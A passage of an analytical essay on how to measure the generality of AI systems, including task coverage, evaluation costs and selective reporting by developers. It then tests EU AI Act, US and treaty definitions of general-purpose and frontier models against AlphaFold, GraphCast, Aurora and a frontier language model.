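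How much ability a restricted model retains depends on how the developer restricted it. Training a model to refuse mostly changes when it uses what it knows, and a small amount of further fine-tuning can often reverse this. Some developers try to make a model forget a subject, but models often relearn such material faster than they would learn it from scratch, which suggests that some of it survives. Leaving the material out of pretraining seems to last longer, because there is less to recover. A model may also recover only part of an ability, such as answering exam questions on a subject but not doing practical work in it.

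For a restricted model, the evaluator should report coverage twice, once for the product as sold and once after a stated amount of adaptation. Outsiders can measure coverage after adaptation only if the developer allows fine-tuning or releases the model's parameters.

### Systems that cannot read the questions

Stormer would score zero on the Zephyrus benchmark on its own, because every question is in English and Stormer takes only grids of numbers. That zero would reflect its interface rather than its forecasting ability, since the agent got none of the two types of forecasting question right without Stormer.

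Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) discuss the general problem in *Just aware enough*, where they propose a way to evaluate awareness, or the ability to use information to guide action, in artificial systems. They borrow a distinction between competence, which is what a system can do, and performance, which is what it does on one occasion under particular constraints. Their solution comes from animal research, where scientists adapt the same test to the bodies and senses of different species. They would test for the same ability in every system but change the task to suit each one.

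An evaluator can give Stormer the weather grid directly and compare its output with the weather that followed. This works when the task has a natural numerical form, but not for translation, where the adapter would have to do the translating itself. An evaluator can check for this problem by keeping the adapter and replacing the model with an untrained copy. If the score hardly changes, the adapter is producing it.

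Some cells in the table will still have no score because the task can't be given to the system. The evaluator should mark each task as passed, failed, refused or impossible to ask, and report all four totals. If AlphaFold passes one task out of ten and the other nine are impossible to ask, the result is "1 passed, 0 failed, 0 refused, 9 impossible to ask". This is consistent with AlphaFold being narrow, but it doesn't mean that AlphaFold failed nine tasks.

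### What the tests cost

Cost limits how many tasks an evaluator can include. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts by 9 language models on 9 benchmarks of multi-step work, including coding and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000. Using the same leaderboard's data, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent across its set of benchmarks at roughly $800. A single run of GAIA, a test of general assistant work, can cost up to $2,829. *EarlyEval* (2026) notes that developers may repeat such runs dozens of times.

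The cost of running an evaluation depends heavily on the system under test. At April 2025 prices, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates that the hardest level of GAIA cost $1,265 with GPT-4.5 and $9.37 with DeepSeek-R1, a 135-fold difference. The software around the model also affects the cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that costs on identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations.

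These are mostly fees for running finished models. Evaluating scientific models can cost more, because a fair comparison may involve training. According to Hugging Face, testing one new architecture on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, takes about 960 hours on an H100 (a high-end AI processor), or 40 days on a single chip.

Testing on fewer tasks saves money, but it suits some measures better than others. Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, which cuts the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. The shorter tests rank agents in nearly the same order as the full ones, but they predict the actual scores much less reliably, especially when the software around the model changes. Coverage compares each score with a threshold, so it needs the actual scores. Measuring how evenly a system performs requires the very easy and very hard tasks, which this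 method removes.

### How a developer could shift the result

A developer might want a system to look general in an advertisement and narrow to a regulator, and could often make it look either way without changing it. For example, a hypothetical weather assistant might combine a weather model with a general language model and refuse to discuss anything except the weather.

The full list has two weather tasks and eight written tasks. The assistant scores 0.95 on both weather tasks. With the restriction removed, it scores at least 0.9 on three written tasks, between 0.7 and 0.9 on another three, and less than 0.7 on the other two.

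| Version tested | Tasks | Threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| As sold | All ten | 0.7 | 20% |
| Restriction removed | All ten | 0.9 | 50% |
| Restriction removed | All ten | 0.7 | 80% |
| As sold | Weather only | 0.7 | 100% |

Every row is accurate, and a developer could publish any one of them. A reader would take the system for a specialist from the 20% alone and for a general assistant from the 80% alone.

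Smaller choices give developers more room to select their results. Kapoor and Stroebl found that setting models to reason at greater length lowered accuracy in most of their runs, so a developer could try several settings and report the most convenient one. Readers may not be able to tell that this happened. Xu and colleagues describe a pilot audit of 12 benchmark papers, which found that some left out the software around the agent and that none of the eight papers on agents reported running costs.

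Disclosure is a partial remedy. The leaderboard for *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI research assistants, records the cost of each entry and whether the agent used the standard tools. That makes entries easier to compare, but it doesn't stop developers from choosing tests that favor their own systems. Preventing that requires someone else to make such choices, preferably before seeing any results.

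### A procedure, applied to Aurora

An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the boundary, including the model version, instructions, tools and any human help.
2. Have people with no stake in the result draw up the task list and its weights, and keep some tasks hidden.
3. Choose a difficulty scale for each task.
4. Set an adaptation budget in examples and computing.
5. Set a pass mark for each task, and publish all five choices before testing.

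Aurora can serve as the example.

The system's boundary includes the pretrained model and any copies the evaluator fine-tunes within the budget. It excludes language models and other forecasting systems. The main gap is human effort, because Bodnar and colleagues didn't report how much of the four to eight weeks per adaptation went into redesigning the network, and another model might not get that help.

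Independent test tasks exist for weather alone. The Zephyrus benchmark draws on WeatherBench 2, a public collection that includes global weather records from 1979 to 2022, and researchers other than Aurora's developers wrote or checked the benchmark's tasks. But its questions are in English and are all about weather and climate. No one seems to have published a list that mixes forecasting with unrelated tasks in a form that Aurora can accept. Suppose an independent panel writes one with ten equally weighted tasks. Three are forecasting high-resolution weather, ocean waves and air pollution, and the other seven have nothing to do with the Earth's atmosphere or oceans.

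Lead time works as a measure of difficulty for forecasts. The Zephyrus benchmark has its own difficulty levels, but they depend on how complicated the tool use is, so many plain forecasts count as only medium difficulty. Without a common scale across domains, the evaluator can set levels within each task, such as forecasts for one, five and ten days ahead, but shouldn't average them across domains.

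An adaptation budget of 10% of the processor-steps used in pretraining would allow the published fine-tuning runs for waves and high-resolution weather, but not the run for air pollution, which took 31%. A smaller run might have been enough for pollution, but no published results show this. The learning curves needed to calculate an adaptation ratio are also missing.

Weather agencies' systems provide a demanding standard. If the pass mark is matching or beating them on 80% of targets, Aurora passes on high-resolution weather and waves. With a pass mark of 70%, it also passes on air pollution (74%), provided that the budget is at least 31%. For tasks with no established system, the panel would need another standard, such as the best simple method.

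Aurora therefore passes two or three of the ten tasks on published evidence, and nobody has tested it on the other seven. Under the stricter budget and pass mark, its coverage could be anywhere from 20% to 90%. I strongly expect it to be near the bottom of that range, though this is untested.

The evaluator could save money by first testing Aurora on the simulated fluids in The Well, although someone would have to convert the data to Aurora's format. If pretraining gave no advantage on those fluids, there would be little reason to pay for tests on more distant tasks.

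## Training compute, output type and stated purpose as legal tests

Classifying Aurora by the procedure in the previous section would take an independent panel, a set of hidden tasks and extensive fine-tuning. Regulators can't do that for every model. When the European Commission published its test for generality in 2025, Epoch AI had already identified at least 201 models above the test's computing threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Lawmakers have therefore looked for facts that a developer can report without testing the model, such as its training compute, output type and stated purpose.

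### The definition in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a "wide range of distinct tasks" and can become part of many other products. The definition applies however the developer sells the model, but models used only for research or prototyping are exempt until they reach the market. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Specialist models don't trigger these duties, though other parts of the Act may still apply to them.

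The Act's definition is close to a definition of coverage, but it doesn't list tasks or set a pass mark for "competently". The legislators meant to regulate by ability. The recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97*, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose, bases the definition on what a model can do.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the definition. It considers a precise list of capabilities and tasks "not feasible", because models have such a wide variety of uses. Instead, it presumes that a model is general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

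- Its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.
- It can generate language (as text or speech), or turn text into images or video.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one calculation with numbers in the format computers use for decimals, such as multiplying 2.5 by 0.3. In its worked examples, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia A100 processor averages 150 trillion FLOP per second during training. At that rate, one A100 would need about 21 years to perform 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

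The Commission chose computing because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can easily estimate. For many language models, the estimate is:

$$C \approx 6 \, P \, D$$

A language model's training compute is roughly *C* ≈ 6*PD*, where *C* is in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model trained on. By this estimate, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, used about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The EU AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has capabilities matching the most advanced models, and gives its provider further duties, such as assessing and reducing large-scale risks.

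The Commission justifies the second condition by saying that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It accepts that image and video generators are usually narrower, but includes them because they can produce many kinds of picture.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule". In exceptional cases, a model that meets it does not count as general-purpose because it lacks generality. A model that doesn't meet it can still count if it has the required breadth. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

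### The examples lead back to counting tasks

The European Commission illustrates the criterion with hypothetical models. Each model in this table took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, ten times the threshold.

| Model | Meets the criterion? | Commission's view |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of internet text | Yes | Likely general-purpose |
| Transcribes speech | Yes | Not general-purpose if it can do only that |
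| Makes music from text prompts that include lyrics | Yes, because singing counts as speech | Not general-purpose if it can do only that |
| Fills in missing parts of images | Yes | Not general-purpose if it can do only that |
| Plays chess or video games | No | Not general-purpose |
| Models weather patterns or physical systems | No | Not general-purpose |

The chess and weather models fail on output type. The speech transcriber passes on training compute and, because a transcript is text, on output type. The Commission then excludes it for performing only "a narrow set of tasks". That is surely right, but it depends on the judgement the Commission wanted to avoid. Someone has to decide, without a rule in the guidelines, that transcribing a court hearing in Finnish, a doctor's dictation and the dialogue of a film is one narrow set of tasks rather than three distinct ones.

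The Commission treats a model that turns a text prompt into a song as narrow, while one that turns a text prompt into a picture may be general-purpose. It doesn't explain the difference. Pictures may have more varied uses than songs, since they include diagrams, product designs and illustrations for lessons, but songs also serve advertising, worship, dancing and teaching children the alphabet.

In its weather example, the Commission groups tasks even more broadly, treating "weather patterns or physical systems" as one narrow set. That set could include air pollution, ocean waves, the flow of oil through a pipe and perhaps the folding of a protein. Aurora would then count as no broader than GraphCast, even though it performs several tasks.

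The image examples also fit the criterion poorly. The Commission says that a model for filling in missing parts of images meets the criterion because it generates images. But the criterion requires the model to turn text into images, and this one starts from a damaged image. The mistake doesn't change the model's classification, because the exception leads to the same result either way.

When the criterion of training compute and output type conflicts with the number of tasks a model can perform, the number of tasks decides. Compute and output type therefore create only a presumption, and the law still defines generality as an unspecified form of task coverage. The presumption is useful because most models above the compute threshold that generate language are ordinary language models, and nobody needs to count their tasks to know that they can perform many.

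### What training compute misses

Training compute measures how much computation went into a model, all of which could have gone into one skill. If Google DeepMind trained a new AlphaFold with a hundred times the compute of the original, the model would pass the threshold even if it could only predict protein structures. Judged by compute alone, a specialist could therefore look more general just by getting better at its speciality, which the output condition prevents.

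Broad models can also take little computing to train. Developers often use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the Commission doesn't require them to count the computing that trained the larger model. A distilled model could therefore have much of a frontier model's breadth and remain below the 10<sup>23</sup> threshold. Better training methods also reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold covers fewer broad models each year.

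Training a larger model doesn't always take more computation. The Commission based its threshold on estimates for eight unnamed models, most of which have between one and four billion parameters. One language model with 3.8 billion parameters was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens using about 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which is below the threshold, while another with only 600 million parameters was trained on 36 trillion tokens using about 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which is above it.

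Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* reports that the Commission had proposed a threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in its consultation, then raised it tenfold and added the condition on output. The Commission explains that several of its original reference models came from universities and non-profit researchers, and that it later decided they were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. That is a reasonable way to decide whom to regulate, but it is unrelated to how many tasks a model trained with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP can perform.

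### Estimates for the four systems

The European Commission also gives a formula based on hardware, which suits models that don't process text:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

*N* is the number of processors, *L* is the training time in seconds, *H* is each processor's peak speed and *U* is the average share of that speed in use. Aurora's main pretraining run took about two and a half weeks, or 1.5 million seconds, on 32 processors. With the Commission's assumptions for an A100 (a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second and 50% use), that gives about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, roughly a fourteenth of the threshold. Even at the peak speed the Commission assumes for the newer H100, the total would be less than a quarter of the threshold. Counting the second pretraining run and all the fine-tuning would about double the total.

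Training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 of Google's AI chips, or around 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP at 50% use. Training AlphaFold took about 11 days on 128 cores of an older Google chip, or 3 to 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Anthropic hasn't published a figure for Claude Fable 5.2, but a frontier model from 2026 almost certainly took at least as much compute to train as Llama 3.1 405B did in 2024.

All three specialists therefore fail both conditions. AlphaFold's and GraphCast's outputs are coordinates and grids of numbers, and so are Aurora's forecasts.

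A protein language model is harder to classify because it writes amino acid sequences as strings of letters, and the Commission counts computer code as text but doesn't mention biological sequences. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate and reason, which suggests that amino acid sequences shouldn't count as text.

### Aurora and the billion-parameter rule

An older proxy in the AI Act classifies Aurora differently. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 98 Model determination based on parameters*, a model counts as significantly general, and as competent at many different tasks, if it has "at least a billion of parameters" and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. In self-supervision, the right answers come from the data itself, as when a language model predicts the next word of an existing text.

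Aurora has 1.3 billion parameters and was pretrained on over a million hours of atmospheric data to predict the next snapshot from earlier ones. This is self-supervision in much the same sense as training a language model to predict the next word. Under a literal reading of the recital, Aurora is a model of significant generality.

A lawyer could dispute this conclusion. The recital doesn't specify how much data is "large", and Aurora's training used much less compute than is typical for a language model of its size. Much of its data also came from physics simulations, so the lawyer could argue that Aurora was learning to imitate other programs' answers. But next-step prediction works the same way on simulated and measured data. The drafters probably had language models in mind, and for those a billion parameters and a lot of data usually do mean some breadth.

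The Commission says its approach builds on the recital, but its weather example contradicts the recital's literal meaning for a large weather model trained this way. A recital can help a court interpret a law but can't override the law's articles, so the definition would prevail, and Aurora's classification would still depend on whether its tasks are distinct.

GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters and AlphaFold roughly 93 million, so both are far below the one-billion threshold. A version of GraphCast 30 times larger, with the same design and training data, would exceed that threshold but still only forecast the weather.

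### One model or several

The European Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run, and counts everything the same developer does to it afterwards as part of the same model. Under this approach, Aurora's versions for weather, waves and air pollution would be one model with several abilities rather than several narrow models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would presumably also be one model, since they have the same trained parameters.

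A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model also becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the rule applied to Aurora, an outside company that repeated the air-pollution adaptation, which took about 31% as many steps as pretraining, would fall just short of that threshold. It would not become a provider, even though it had given the model a new ability.

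### Stated purpose

The Act also has stricter rules for high-risk systems, including some used in recruitment, policing and critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the system's intended purpose.

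The stated-purpose test is easy to apply, and it works equally well for language models and weather models. But it doesn't measure breadth, because a provider could narrow a system's stated purpose by rewriting the manual without changing any parameters. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model avoids this weakness because it depends on what the model can do.

Purpose also explains why El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that the Act restricts some specialised models more than general ones. A tool that only ranks job applicants can count as high-risk because of what employers use it for, even though it is narrow. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the law should regulate breadth or harm, which cannot be settled by measuring generality.

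### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission published its guidelines as a draft on 18 July 2025, with formal adoption to follow translation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The text is now available in all 24 official languages. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, which lists the Commission's guidelines up to July 2026, still gives the original date and no revision. Mayer Brown gives two dates in 2026 but describes the same threshold of 10<sup>23</sup>, so the dates are probably a mistake rather than a sign of a new version.

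The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests concerned safety and security, and the other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

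These requests presuppose that the recipients provide general-purpose models. There doesn't appear to be any public decision yet on a disputed case, such as a large scientific model or a transcriber with unusual range. The EU did classify ChatGPT at the end of August, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* explains that ChatGPT was classified because it has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, which is a measure of popularity.

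### Other laws and a draft treaty

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, combined the same criteria differently in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, a model had to be trained on broad data, contain at least tens of billions of parameters, and be "applicable across a wide range of contexts". It also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health.

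Executive Order 14110 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if it was trained primarily on biological sequences, until the government set its own technical conditions. The limit for these specialist models was a thousand times lower because the drafters worried about what the models could help people make. The EU uses the same number to help identify general models. AlphaFold would have been well below the lower limit, but ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, was above it, with about 10<sup>24</sup> training operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

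California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". A frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including later fine-tuning. The adaptability condition brings this definition closer to latent generality than the EU's, since a model could qualify through tasks it can't yet do. But SB 53 sets no limit on how much adaptation is allowed, and without a limit almost any neural network can be adapted to almost anything.

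The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined frontier models by training compute and cost, regardless of breadth. It covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million of computing to train, and models distilled from them at a cost of over $5 million. A weather model that met these thresholds would have counted as a frontier model. The distillation clause closed the gap that the EU's threshold leaves open. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

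The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, whether or not the model is general. The body running the agreement could permit exceptions for fields such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Exempting named fields avoids defining "narrow", but somebody would have to check that a large model trained for medicine couldn't do much else. A medical model that reads patients' notes and writes advice would probably be a language model with most of a language model's abilities.

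### Verdict on the four systems

The table applies each test to the trained models. It uses the versions of the American laws that set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, and it treats Aurora's fine-tuned versions as part of Aurora.

| System | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | EU criterion | EU billion-parameter rule | California's frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | 3–4 × 10<sup>21</sup> | Not general | Not general | No |
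| GraphCast | About 10<sup>22</sup> | Not general | Not general | No |
| Aurora | About 10<sup>22</sup> | Not general | Arguably general | No |
| Fable 5.2 | Unpublished, probably above 10<sup>25</sup> | General | General | Probably yes |

The Commission's criterion classifies all four systems as expected and takes far less work to apply than any test of performance. AlphaFold's classification also wouldn't change if the system improved, however much computing that took, because it still wouldn't generate language. But the criterion puts Aurora in the same category as AlphaFold.

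The criterion works largely because the broadest systems that developers build today happen to produce language. If a company trained one model to forecast weather, predict protein structures, design circuits and control robots, and the model produced only numbers, it would fail the output condition despite its breadth. The Commission could still classify it as general-purpose under the exception, but it would have to decide how many distinct tasks the model performs.
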